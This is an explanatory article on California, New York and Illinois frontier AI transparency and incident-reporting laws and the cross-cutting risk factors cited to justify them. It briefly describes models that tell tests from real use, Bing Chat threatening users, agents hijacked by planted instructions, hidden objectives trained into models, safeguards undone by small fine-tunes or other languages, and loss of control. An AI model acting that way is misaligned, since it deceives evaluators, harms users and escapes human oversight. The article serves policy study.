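# Transparency and incident-reporting laws for frontier AI, and the shared risk factors behind them

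## Hazards, risk factors and the kinds of law that answer them

Frontier AI transparency laws require developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models to publish how they manage severe dangers and to report serious incidents to a government agency. California enacted the first in the United States, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. New York followed in December 2025 with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the California statute as an attempt to turn years of voluntary company promises into duties that a state can enforce. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three laws are now similar enough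 to amount to a de facto national standard, since developers run their models across the country.

All three statutes mainly require companies to disclose information, and none sets a level of safety that a model must reach before release. The argument for this approach is that a few conditions, including secrecy inside companies and weak incentives to spend on safety, make many different AI dangers worse, so a law that eases one of those conditions might help against all of those dangers. Critics doubt this. To judge the dispute, a reader first needs some idea of what only the companies know, and then some vocabulary.

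### Frontier models, and who knows what about them

After vetoing an earlier, stricter bill, Governor Gavin Newsom of California asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), starts with foundation models, which are general-purpose systems that take large amounts of data and computing power to build and can then support many different applications. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models at a given time. The report's examples, from March 2025, include Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 and o3. Their makers have since released more capable models, so a statute that listed models by name would have been out of date within months.

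SB 53, as reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. New York and Illinois use the same threshold. Computing power is a proxy for capability, which is harder to measure. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), in its analysis of the bill for California legislators, reasoned that AI has progressed mostly through the use of more resources in training, so the frontier models of any period are generally those trained with the most computation.

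Few organisations can afford to train a leading AI model. Training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition of an assessment that governments started at a 2023 summit. If the trend holds, the largest training runs will cost over $1 billion by 2027. A university laboratory that doubts a drug company's result can sometimes repeat the experiment, but it can't afford to repeat a training run of this size.

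Outsiders therefore depend on what developers choose to tell them. Developers know what data they used, what safety problems arose during development and how their models did in internal tests, but Bengio and colleagues find that much of this stays undisclosed. Developers have good reasons for withholding some of it, such as protecting trade secrets or keeping a model secure. Withholding information can also hide bad practice, such as training on copyrighted material without a licence.

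The gap is widest for models that a company uses but has not released. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers increasingly use their best models internally for AI research, with little outside oversight. After a public release, customers run into failures and independent researchers can test the product. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that external deployment, unlike internal deployment, produces signals that a regulator can observe.

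Governments can be late to respond to new AI capabilities. In April 2026 Anthropic, a leading developer, gave a restricted release to Mythos, a model that could find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems on its own. The Trump administration first explored reviewing the most capable models before release only after this, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The resulting executive order, issued in June, set up a voluntary scheme in which participating companies give the government early access to their models.

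Companies do not necessarily understand their own models well. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers often cannot trace how an input leads to an output, and that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes test results less trustworthy. Developers still know much more than governments do, but a disclosure law can only pass on what someone already knows, so a report to a state agency will not include a dangerous ability that the company's own tests missed.

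### Hazards and risk factors

A hazard is a specific route to harm. A risk factor is a condition that causes no harm by itself but makes one or more hazards more likely or more severe. A cross-cutting risk factor is one that affects many hazards.

A spark from a power line that could start a grass fire is a hazard. Dry weather is a risk factor. It makes the spark more likely to catch and the fire harder to put out, but it doesn't start a fire by itself. It is a cross-cutting risk factor because it has the same effect when the source is lightning or a dropped cigarette. Brush growing under one power line is an ordinary, local risk factor because it matters only to sparks from that line.

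The AI case works the same way. A model's ability to give a novice expert help in making a biological weapon is a hazard. Now suppose its developer is racing rivals and cuts the testing period from two months to two weeks. As Bengio and colleagues describe, a company that delays a release for more tests risks losing customers to a less careful competitor. This pressure to test less is a cross-cutting risk factor. Short testing injures nobody directly, but it leaves the developer unaware of whether the model can help with a pathogen, break into computer networks or escape its operators' control, and the developer will then fail to guard against any of these.

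The term "cross-cutting risk factor" comes from the first international assessment of advanced AI, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024). The report defines it as a condition "that contributes to not one but several risks". It defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so a risk factor can affect either one. Dry weather, for example, makes a fire more likely and increases the area it burns.

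*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) breaks risk down further, with an equation from general risk analysis:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

"Hazard" in the equation means how severe and how common the source of danger is. Exposure is the extent to which people or property lie in its path, and vulnerability is how easily it damages them. A longer version divides the product of these terms by the ability to cope, which for a grass fire would include the fire brigade. The multiplication signs indicate only that the terms interact, so the equation shouldn't be used to calculate a figure for risk. It is still useful for showing that a risk factor raises one of the terms or lowers the ability to cope, without changing the source of danger itself.

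Writers on AI safety define these terms differently. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines a hazard as any event or activity that could cause harm. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which draws on safety engineering, distinguishes a hazard (a potential source of harm) from a hazardous event. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) defines hazards as conditions that can lead a system to produce harm, which is broad enough to include risk factors. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* uses "systemic hazard" for things like poor safety culture and management, which the interim report's vocabulary would class as risk factors. These differences are mostly in labels. The narrower usage, in which a hazard is a route to harm and a risk factor is an underlying condition, is more useful for reading statutes because laws that act on routes look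 very different from laws that act on conditions.

Some cases, such as the theft of model weights, are still hard to classify. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and whoever steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The theft looks like a hazard because it is an event that can lead to harm. It also looks like a risk factor for weapons work, cyberattacks and fraud, because it makes each of these easier for the thief. The classification depends on which event the analysis starts from. The poor computer security at the company that let the thief in is a risk factor either way.

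### Four kinds of rule

A legislature concerned about AI can target a single route to harm, require disclosure, set safety standards for products, or assign liability for harm.

Requiring companies that make DNA to order to screen those orders is a hazard-specific rule. The companies can check each order against the sequences of dangerous pathogens and refuse suspicious ones. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students used chatbots to see how far an untrained person could get towards a pandemic pathogen. Within an hour they had four candidate pathogens and advice on finding DNA suppliers that might not screen. The researchers behind the exercise recommended strict screening, among other measures. A screening rule blocks one step towards a biological weapon, whichever AI model the buyer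 consulted, if any, and the regulator doesn't need information about any AI company. But the rule does nothing about cyberattacks, and a legislature that relied only on such rules would need one for every hazard, including those nobody has thought of yet.

A disclosure duty is a duty to publish information or give it to a government, and incident reporting is one kind. SB 53 requires the larger developers to publish a document on how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, and to add summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. All frontier developers must report certain serious incidents to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). These duties address one risk factor, the information gap between companies and everyone else. California's legislators noted in the Act that major developers already published safety documents voluntarily,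 but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. Disclosure duties can affect the hazards themselves only indirectly, through what officials, customers, investors or the company's own staff do once they have the information, or through what the company does because it expects them to look.

A substantive safety duty regulates the product itself. The best-known American example is SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have required developers to have a full shutdown capability in place before training a model and to take reasonable measures against critical harm, and it would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, in a draft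 that would also override state AI laws. A rule of this type addresses all the hazards it covers at once. It also affects the race between companies, since a developer gains nothing by being first to finish a model that it may not release. But applying the rule requires a way to tell whether a model meets the standard, and Bengio and colleagues find that computer scientists cannot yet give the sort of robust, quantified assurance that older safety-critical industries often have to provide.

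Lawyers draw a related distinction between procedural and substantive duties. A procedural duty requires following a process, such as writing, publishing or reporting, whatever level of safety results. A substantive duty requires reaching a set level of safety, or not releasing a model that falls short of it.

Disclosure duties are procedural, while the ban in SB 1047 was substantive. One clause of SB 53 is harder to classify because it requires a large developer to comply with its safety document as well as publish it. The duty is procedural in origin, since the state sets no level of safety, but it gives the state a firm limit to enforce only if the company writes one into its document.

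Liability after harm is the oldest of these tools and needs no new statute, because ordinary tort law, under which injured people can sue for compensation, already covers AI companies. Much of the damage from an AI system falls on people who never bought or used it, and a company that doesn't have to pay for that damage has too little reason to prevent it. Court-ordered compensation makes the company bear some of the cost. Bengio and colleagues are unsure how well this will work for AI. Harm is hard to trace to a particular design choice, and responsibility is spread over the developer, the firm that built the application and the person who used it. Full information about how companies manage risk also isn't public, so a disclosure duty could make lawsuits easier to bring. Liability is limited for the largest harms because a company cannot pay out more than it has.

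The fines in the new state laws differ from liability. Under SB 53, a developer can pay up to $1 million for a violation such as failing to publish or report, even if nobody was hurt. Illinois also provides for civil penalties, but according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the Act creates no private right of action, so an injured person cannot sue under it. SB 1047 would have come closer to punishing harm. Its penalties for death or bodily harm would have been up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for repeat offences.

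A legislature can combine these tools, and California's did not assume that disclosure would be enough. SB 53's opening findings state that collective safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. This wording describes a substantive duty, but the findings impose no legal obligation.

### Dates

Two international meetings and one failed bill preceded the three state laws. CSIS gives the sequence of events up to the RAISE Act, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini gives the date the Illinois law was signed. As of December 2026, only California's law is in force.

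| Date | Event | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, United Kingdom; governments issue the Bletchley Declaration | No legal force |
| May 2024 | Leading AI companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit | Voluntary |
| September 2024 | Governor Newsom vetoes California's SB 1047 | Never |
| September 29, 2025 | Governor Newsom signs California's SB 53 | January 1, 2026 |
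| December 2025 | Governor Kathy Hochul signs New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature had passed in June | January 1, 2027, as amended |
| 2026 | New York amends the RAISE Act (bill S.8828) | January 1, 2027 |
| July 6, 2026 | Governor JB Pritzker signs Illinois's SB 315 | January 1, 2027; safety frameworks and independent audits from January 1, 2028 |

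## The cross-cutting risk factors named in official assessments

Between 2023 and 2026, governments commissioned four assessments of advanced AI listing conditions that make many hazards worse. The first, *Frontier AI*, is a discussion paper that the UK government (2023) published a week before the Bletchley summit. The other three are successive editions of one international assessment, which independent experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. These documents are official only because governments asked for them. The British paper does not represent government policy, and the two full international editions recommend no specific policies.

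### How the lists changed

The UK government named six cross-cutting risk factors. Designing safe models for open-ended uses, such as free conversation, is difficult. Evaluating their safety is an unsolved problem, and tracking how people deploy and use them is hard. The industry lacks established safety standards, developers have too little incentive to reduce risk, and a few developers may come to dominate the market.

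Bengio (2024), in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, extended the list to eleven. Seven factors were technical:

- the breadth of uses
- developers' poor understanding of how models work inside
- models' pursuit of unintended goals
- the speed at which a fault can reach users worldwide
- immature risk assessment
- harmful behaviour that developers cannot reliably prevent
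- the growing autonomy of AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human supervision

The four societal factors were weak incentives, slow regulation, a lack of transparency that obscures who is liable for harm, and the difficulty of tracking how companies train models and how people use them.

The January 2025 edition, *International AI Safety Report*, covers mostly the same factors but calls them "general challenges", six technical and four societal. It lists them in its chapter on risk management, whereas the interim edition had them in its chapter on risks. The 2025 edition merges unintended goals with harmful behaviour, puts agents first and has no separate item on tracking. It also adds the concern that some AI companies could become so important to the economy that they take excessive risks, expecting governments to rescue them.

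In the February 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues kept the word "challenges" and sorted ten of them into four groups: gaps in scientific understanding, information asymmetries, market failures, and problems of institutional design and coordination. They also narrowed the scope to risks at the frontier of AI capability and left broader concerns such as privacy to other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel that issued a preliminary report in July 2026 (*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, 2026).

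Both glossaries define "risk factor" in roughly the same way, with weak guardrails as an example in 2025 and poor cybersecurity in 2026. But the new heading changes what belongs on the list, because a challenge can make harm harder to manage without making it more likely or more severe. The difficulty of coordinating rules across borders, which gained its own entry in 2026, is mainly an obstacle for governments. The autonomy of agents no longer has an entry among the ten, although it raises the danger directly.

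No two of the documents use the same scheme, but most of their items fit under five heads.

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies hold the information | Tracking of deployment and use | Lack of transparency; tracking of training, deployment and use | Lack of transparency | Undisclosed training data; high costs and unequal access |
| Competition weakens safety incentives | Insufficient incentives | Limited incentives | Competitive pressure | Competition; unclear liability |
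| Testing is immature | Evaluation an open problem; open-ended uses | Immature risk assessment; breadth of uses | Evaluation gap; breadth of uses | Evaluation gap |
| Developers understand their models poorly | Discussed under evaluation | Unknown inner workings; unintended goals; harmful behaviour | Unknown inner workings; persistent harmful behaviour | Unexplained outputs; training goals that miss the intention |
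| Technology outpaces rules | No established safety standards | Regulation lags | Governance lags | Legislation lags; cross-border gaps |
| Items that fit none of the five | Market concentration | Rapid worldwide spread; autonomous agents | Rapid worldwide spread; autonomous agents; industry consolidation | Reliance on a few models |

The first row changed most. In 2023, the closest item was about what users do with models after release. In 2024 and 2025, the assessments mentioned secrecy inside companies mainly as a reason liability would be hard to establish. By 2026, the information gap was its own category, the one that disclosure laws address.

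The last row shows that the lists attribute weak safety to competition but also name concentration, which is a shortage of competition, as a risk factor. Both can be right, since a few very large companies can race one another while each expects to be rescued if it fails. But a remedy for one problem, such as helping new companies enter the market, could make the other worse.

### The evidence for the five factors

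When developers keep their training data secret, outsiders cannot tell whether they filtered it for safety. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering kept models from acquiring knowledge of biological threats or the ability to generate child sexual abuse material. Outsiders also rely on developers' own security reports for much of the evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks. In one report from November 2025, a developer described an attacker who had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion.

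This evidence shows that the information would be useful to governments, but not that secrecy has caused an attack. Some secrecy also protects people, because a full account of how a model performed on weapons tasks might help someone build a weapon. The 2026 edition counts new disclosure and incident-reporting rules in several jurisdictions as a possible improvement, but says it is too early to know how useful they are.

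The argument that competition raises risk rests more on economic theory. The *International AI Safety Report* gives an estimate of $40 million to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, compared with a few cents to answer a query. When serving another customer costs so little, the leader can capture most of the market, which adds to the pressure on developers to cut short their tests for weapons knowledge and hacking skill. Their incentive to test is weaker still when the harm falls on outsiders, such as people depicted without their consent in AI-generated sexual images.

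As evidence, the 2025 edition cites early commercial airlines, some of which cut corners on safety procedures to keep fares competitive. It notes that direct studies of safety investment in AI are lacking. The 2026 edition does not fill that gap, and it includes a partial counterexample. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all released models with extra safeguards against biological or chemical misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic had no definitive evidence that their models had reached the dangerous level, but added the safeguards because they could not rule it out. Competition evidently leaves room for some precaution, though nobody has measured how much precaution it removes.

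Of the five risk factors, immature testing has the best evidence. Bengio and colleagues describe an AI system that placed in the top 3% of picoCTF, a high-school-level hacking contest, but solved no challenges in PlaidCTF, a professional one, so its score on the first was a poor guide to its performance on the second. Tests can also understate ability. Outside testers have reportedly found that some models, when equipped with extra software, were better at hacking than pre-release tests had shown.

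Researchers testing for biological risks could break national security laws or weapons treaties if they studied real weapons tasks, so they often use harmless stand-ins, such as culturing low-risk bacteria, and have to judge how far the results carry over. Ordinary benchmarks also miss some failures. In one study, language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the original models.

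Weak tests can exaggerate a danger as easily as miss it, so they don't always increase risk. They do the most harm when a developer treats a good result as proof of safety.

Poor understanding of models is a separate problem from poor testing, though it is one reason developers rely so heavily on tests. Bengio's interim report compares scientists' understanding of these systems to their understanding of brains or cells, rather than of aeroplanes or power plants, for which engineers have blueprints. As a result, safeguards fail in ways nobody planned for. A model that refuses a harmful request in English may comply in a language that was rare in its training data. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a case in which further training on only ten harmful examples could undo the safeguards of GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model. Such a weakness helps people who want to make malware as well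 as those who want to make a toxin.

Another hazard is tampering, in which someone secretly interferes with a model's development so that it later serves a hidden purpose. A developer that cannot read its model's inner workings might never find the change. The 2026 evidence on tampering is limited. Researchers have trained simple hidden objectives into models in experiments, but Bengio and colleagues note that nobody has established whether tampering is feasible in practice, and some researchers expect ordinary security measures to be enough.

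The last factor is that the technology changes faster than the rules. The best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years. For example, some rules, including the three state laws, determine which models they cover by the computation used in training. Developers have since learned to make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which a training threshold doesn't count. Models could therefore become better at hacking or gain biological knowledge without any new model coming under the law.

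Assessments become outdated, as statutes do. The 2026 edition drew on evidence published before December 2025 and found that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage cyberattacks. Anthropic's Mythos, which is skilled at finding vulnerabilities without help, followed in April 2026. This lag is one source of what the two full editions call the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting before the facts are clear and waiting while the danger grows.

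### Open weights and autonomous agents

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and the four documents classify this practice differently. The UK government discussed it under tracking, because private use of a downloaded copy would probably go undetected. Bengio's interim report discussed it under rapid spread, because nobody can recall the copies. The 2025 edition calls the inability to withdraw a released model a "risk factor", though its headings no longer use the term.

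That label is right on the narrow definition, because a download injures nobody until someone uses the model for a fraud or an attack. But the strength of the factor varies greatly between hazards. The *International AI Safety Report* cites several studies which found that the open release of image generators such as Stable Diffusion led to a significant increase in child sexual abuse material and in intimate images made without consent. For biological weapons, early studies found that people with a 2023 chatbot obtained relevant information at about the same rate as people who had only the internet.

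The biological result is now dated. Bengio and colleagues describe a more recent study in which models without safeguards gave substantial help on tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon. Since users can remove an open model's safeguards fairly easily, the finding suggests that open release becomes a more important factor in this risk as models improve.

Open release also eases another factor on the list, because researchers outside the company can examine the model. It could raise or lower overall risk, so many experts prefer to ask about marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what people can already do with other tools. The 2025 edition warns that this test has a flaw, because a long series of small, acceptable increases can add up to a danger that nobody would have accepted in a single step.

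The autonomy of AI agents is a risk factor for scams and intrusions because it makes them faster and cheaper to run, though people could still run them without it, using a chatbot's advice. Autonomy also raises the risk of accidents, since people have fewer chances to step in before an error does damage. It also gives attackers a new opportunity, because they can hijack an agent by planting instructions where it will come across them.

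Loss of control is the exception, because autonomy is part of how the harm happens. The term refers to AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it, and a system that never acts by itself could hardly get into that state. In the more ordinary case of an agent that breaks into a company's network, the break-in is the hazard, and the agent's autonomy made it more likely.

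### Whether a factor that worsens everything explains anything

If poor understanding of models worsens every hazard, it cannot explain why one hazard grows faster than another. Bengio and colleagues judge that AI very likely contributed to the recent rise in phishing and deepfakes, but that it played a limited role in the rise of data theft, probably secondary to other causes. Competition, secrecy and immature testing were present during both trends, so the difference has to come from something specific to each hazard, such as what the models are good at. The risk from biological weapons also depends on equipment and regulated materials that a chatbot cannot supply.

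A shared factor can still explain differences between companies, or between one year and the next. Researchers could show that smoking worsens many diseases because people differ in how much they smoke. A survey would find no link if everyone smoked the same amount. AI developers also differ in how long they test and how much they publish. If hurried testing is a cross-cutting factor, the developers who hurry most should have more failures of several unrelated kinds than developers of similarly capable models who hurry less. Until someone checks this prediction, the claim that these factors cause many kinds of harm is plausible but largely an inference from how each factor ought to work, though it is better supported for testing than for competition.

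The factors also make one another worse. Competition gives companies a reason to keep their methods secret, and secrecy about test methods makes it harder for outsiders to improve the tests. A list of five factors may therefore describe only two or three underlying problems, and a law that addresses only secrecy leaves in place the competition that causes some of it.

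## The argument from shared risk factors to disclosure duties

California, New York and Illinois chose to act on secrecy, which is only one of the shared risk factors and is partly caused by competition. Their reasoning comes largely from the report that Governor Newsom requested after vetoing SB 1047. Bommasani and colleagues finished the report in June 2025. They took no side on any bill, but SB 53 follows the approach they outlined.

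### The evidence dilemma

Legislators who act early on AI may pass rules that prove useless or unnecessary, and those who wait may be too late to prevent harm. Bommasani and colleagues take this "evidence dilemma" from Bengio's assessments and build their advice around it.

They illustrate the danger of waiting with the early internet, which was designed for a small community of trusted users. Researchers knew of its security weaknesses long before 1988, when a Cornell graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant only to count the machines on the network. The program copied itself out of control and compromised 5–10% of those machines within a day. A court convicted Morris, but the weaknesses remained, and by the time the internet became commercial they were too deeply built in to remove.

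One test of whether the evidence justifies a new rule is marginal risk, the risk AI adds beyond that of older tools such as search engines. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers centre their decisions on it, as does Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, but they draw opposite conclusions. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes Casado's view that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risks, which he thinks are still mostly hypothetical. Bommasani and colleagues instead treat the missing evidence as a reason to pass laws that produce it.

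Casper and colleagues explain why the second position is coherent by distinguishing substantive duties from procedural ones. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a nutrition label is procedural. Ignorance about an ingredient can be a fair reason to delay banning it, but it makes the label more useful. They list 15 procedural duties that would generate evidence about AI, from registering models to reporting incidents, and none depends on which hazard turns out to be real. By their count, the United States had fully adopted one of the 15 as of February 2025, a government institute for studying AI.

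Casper and colleagues were directly criticizing a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which asked for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. They found its proposed milestones too vague for anyone to know when researchers had reached them. They also pointed out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had used demands for more proof to delay regulation for decades. Five of the article's seventeen authors later worked on the California report, but the criticism mostly doesn't apply to that report. It accepts simulations, predictions and historical comparisons as evidence, since people can know that a nuclear weapon would do great harm without seeing one explode. It also recommends policies that generate evidence now.

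### Five premises

The case Bommasani and colleagues make needs five premises when written as a formal argument. They never set it out that way, and some of the premises are reconstructions that fill gaps in their published reasoning.

1. Several severe hazards share causes. This is a reconstruction, and it comes from Bengio's assessments. Bommasani and colleagues sort dangers into misuse, malfunctions and systemic effects without tracing them to common causes.
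2. The evidence that governments need sits largely inside the companies. Bommasani and colleagues state this outright, writing that developers hold "the most holistic information about their models' capabilities and risks".
3. Companies will not reliably share that evidence unless someone makes them. This is partly stated. Bommasani and colleagues document "systemic opacity" in the industry and describe older industries that hid what they knew, but they decline to predict that AI companies will behave the same way.
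4. Better evidence will improve later decisions. They state this too, about the decisions of consumers and the public as well as those of future policymakers.
5. Requiring disclosure costs less than imposing a prescriptive rule that turns out to be wrong. They do argue that disclosure is cheap. The comparison with a mistaken rule is a reconstruction, although Casper and colleagues come close to it when they say that procedural rules usually burden companies much less than substantive ones.

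The conclusion is that governments should require disclosure now and use what they learn to decide whether stricter rules are worthwhile.

Bommasani and colleagues call their approach "trust but verify". The government trusts developers to know their own technology best and has them publish how they assess and reduce its risks. Publication is only half of the approach, because other people must then check what the developers have published. Independent researchers can do this by testing the models, but many companies' terms of service currently forbid it, so the report recommends legal protection for such research. Employees also need protection if they report that a company has broken its own safety policy, because the breach may not be illegal. Finally, a system for reporting adverse events, meaning harms and malfunctions after release, shows whether the company's predictions were right.

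### Shared causes, with a sum

More than 60 people and organisations commented on a draft of the report, and some wanted rules for particular uses of AI instead, especially where the risks are critical. Their preference suggests an objection to starting from shared causes, which is that a cause can contribute to ten hazards and matter little to any of them. Acting on that cause would reduce each hazard only slightly, while a rule aimed at one hazard, such as a requirement to screen DNA orders, might reduce that hazard a lot.

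Which approach is better depends on the size of the effects, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose three hazards have a 1%, a 0.5% and a 0.2% chance of causing a disaster in any given year, or 1.7 percentage points in total. (Adding them counts a year with two disasters twice, but this changes the total by less than 0.01 points.) The table shows how many points each policy would remove.

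| Hazard | Yearly probability | Measure that cuts all three by a fifth | Rule that cuts only the largest by 30% | Disclosure that cuts all three by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 1% | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Middle | 0.5% | 0.10 | 0 | 0.025 |
| Smallest | 0.2% | 0.04 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Total | 1.7% | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.085 |

A measure that cut all three hazards by a fifth would achieve slightly more than the rule against the largest one. If disclosure cut each hazard by 5%, it would achieve little more than a quarter of what the rule does. It would have to cut each by almost 18% to match the rule. Nobody has measured how much disclosure actually reduces these hazards, so shared causes alone can't show that a disclosure law is the better choice.

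One reply is that disclosure also covers hazards that nobody has listed. Bommasani and colleagues count this among the benefits of adverse event reporting, because a regulator can ask for reports of any serious harm without first guessing how it will happen. At 5%, though, disclosure would match the rule only if the unlisted hazards added another 4.3 points of yearly risk, two and a half times as much as the three known hazards combined.

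A better reply is that a legislature can have both, and that disclosure might help it choose the rule. To write the 30% rule, legislators have to know which hazard is largest and what would reduce it. They often don't, which is the evidence dilemma. Suppose that company reports made them 50 percentage points more likely to pass the rule later. That would remove about another 0.14 points a year on average once the rule was in force, more than publication removed directly. Most of the benefit in this example comes from the later decision, so the argument depends heavily on the premise that better evidence leads to better decisions.

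The sum also treats all disasters as equally bad. If the rarest were ten times as deadly as the others, the measure that cut the risk of all three by a fifth would prevent more than twice as many expected deaths as the rule, which targets the most likely disaster and does not reduce the risk of the deadliest.

### What companies know

Companies may not have the evidence that governments want. Bommasani and colleagues admit that developers alone are "simply inadequate at fully understanding the technology", particularly its harms. Others hold some of the missing knowledge. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues note that firms adapting a general model for their own product can accidentally weaken its safety features, and the original developer may never find out.

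This is a good reason to collect reports from users and outside testers too, but the companies' own evidence still matters. In 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned publicly that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons. According to Gailmard and colleagues, he based the warning on internal studies with experts in the field, and the company had not published the supporting evidence. A legislator deciding whether the danger justified a law could only trust Amodei's warning or ignore it.

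### Whether they would share it unasked

Bommasani and colleagues use the tobacco industry as a historical example of how companies handle unwelcome findings. Studies had linked smoking to lung cancer by the early 1950s, and the tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm. For decades, the companies paid for public statements stressing uncertainty and backed research bodies that called for more studies. In 1998 the four largest companies settled with the attorneys general of 52 states and territories, at an estimated cost of $200–240 billion over the first 25 years.

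The energy industry also knew early that its products could warm the climate. In 1968 a report for the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps. Researchers at ExxonMobil later modelled future warming with 63–83% accuracy, but the company publicly described such projections as speculative. In 1980 the Institute published a booklet that played down the risk, six months after a Stanford engineer had told its task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt".

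Independent scientists reached the same conclusions as the tobacco and oil companies and published them, so the companies' secrecy mostly delayed the response to dangers that outsiders had already found. Outside researchers can't repeat a frontier training run, so an AI company that hid a finding might keep it from everyone. But there is no evidence that AI companies are hiding such findings. Bommasani and colleagues say they are not attributing the motives of tobacco or oil companies to AI developers, many of which voluntarily publish safety plans and test results. Several commenters on the draft thought the comparison unfair for the same reason.

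The Foundation Model Transparency Index offers more direct evidence. Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton score each developer out of 100, with one point for each kind of information it discloses, such as the results of pre-release risk tests. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report, also works on the index. The report used the 2024 scores. The newest are in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025).

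| | 2024 index | 2025 index |
|---|---|---|
| Average total score, out of 100 | 58 | 41 |
| How developers acquire training data | 32% | 31% |
| Risks | 47% | 32% |
| Measures to reduce risks | 31% | 37% |
| Effects after release | 15% | 29% |

The 2025 result is close to the 2023 average of 37, but the index changed too much for a direct comparison. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. They also scored four companies for the first time, and two of those, xAI and Midjourney, came last with 14 points each.

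Still, some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies also became less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report about themselves, compared with 30% in 2025.

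Companies are also selective about which results they publish. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 developers disclosed tests of what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release and reported the results when the model came out. They suggest this is because a good capability score helps sell a model, while a published risk could help someone sue. Casper and colleagues give the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft assistant that threatened some of its users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never publicly explained what had caused them, although other developers could have learned from the explanation.

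The strongest counterexample is IBM, which scored 95 with no frontier AI law in force. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company cares about it, and less on industry-wide incentives. Some companies evidently do disclose without a legal duty, but they are not the ones that matter most here, because frontier laws are aimed at the models that use the most computing power. IBM put the full cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, whereas a leading model costs hundreds of millions. Wan and colleagues found that developers were most secretive about computing power for the models that probably used the most of it.

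These scores support the claim that voluntary disclosure is unreliable, but they measure what companies publish, not how safe the models are. They also predate SB 53, so they are a baseline for judging the law.

### Whether better evidence leads to better decisions

The tobacco case shows that evidence does not guarantee good policy. The US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964. Two years later, after the industry had lobbied against anything stronger, the first federal regulation required one line on each packet stating that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". A bill in South Dakota would have required a skull and crossbones. The science was public by then, but legislators lacked the will to act on it against a rich industry.

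Bommasani and colleagues conclude that disclosures need independent checking so that companies can't distort what the evidence means. Checking would help with distortion, but it would not create political will. Gailmard and colleagues reply, more practically, that using the evidence may not require a new law. The Food and Drug Administration and the federal road safety agency, for example, can already act against unsafe products, including some that contain AI. They need to know where the harm is occurring, and they could learn this from adverse event reports.

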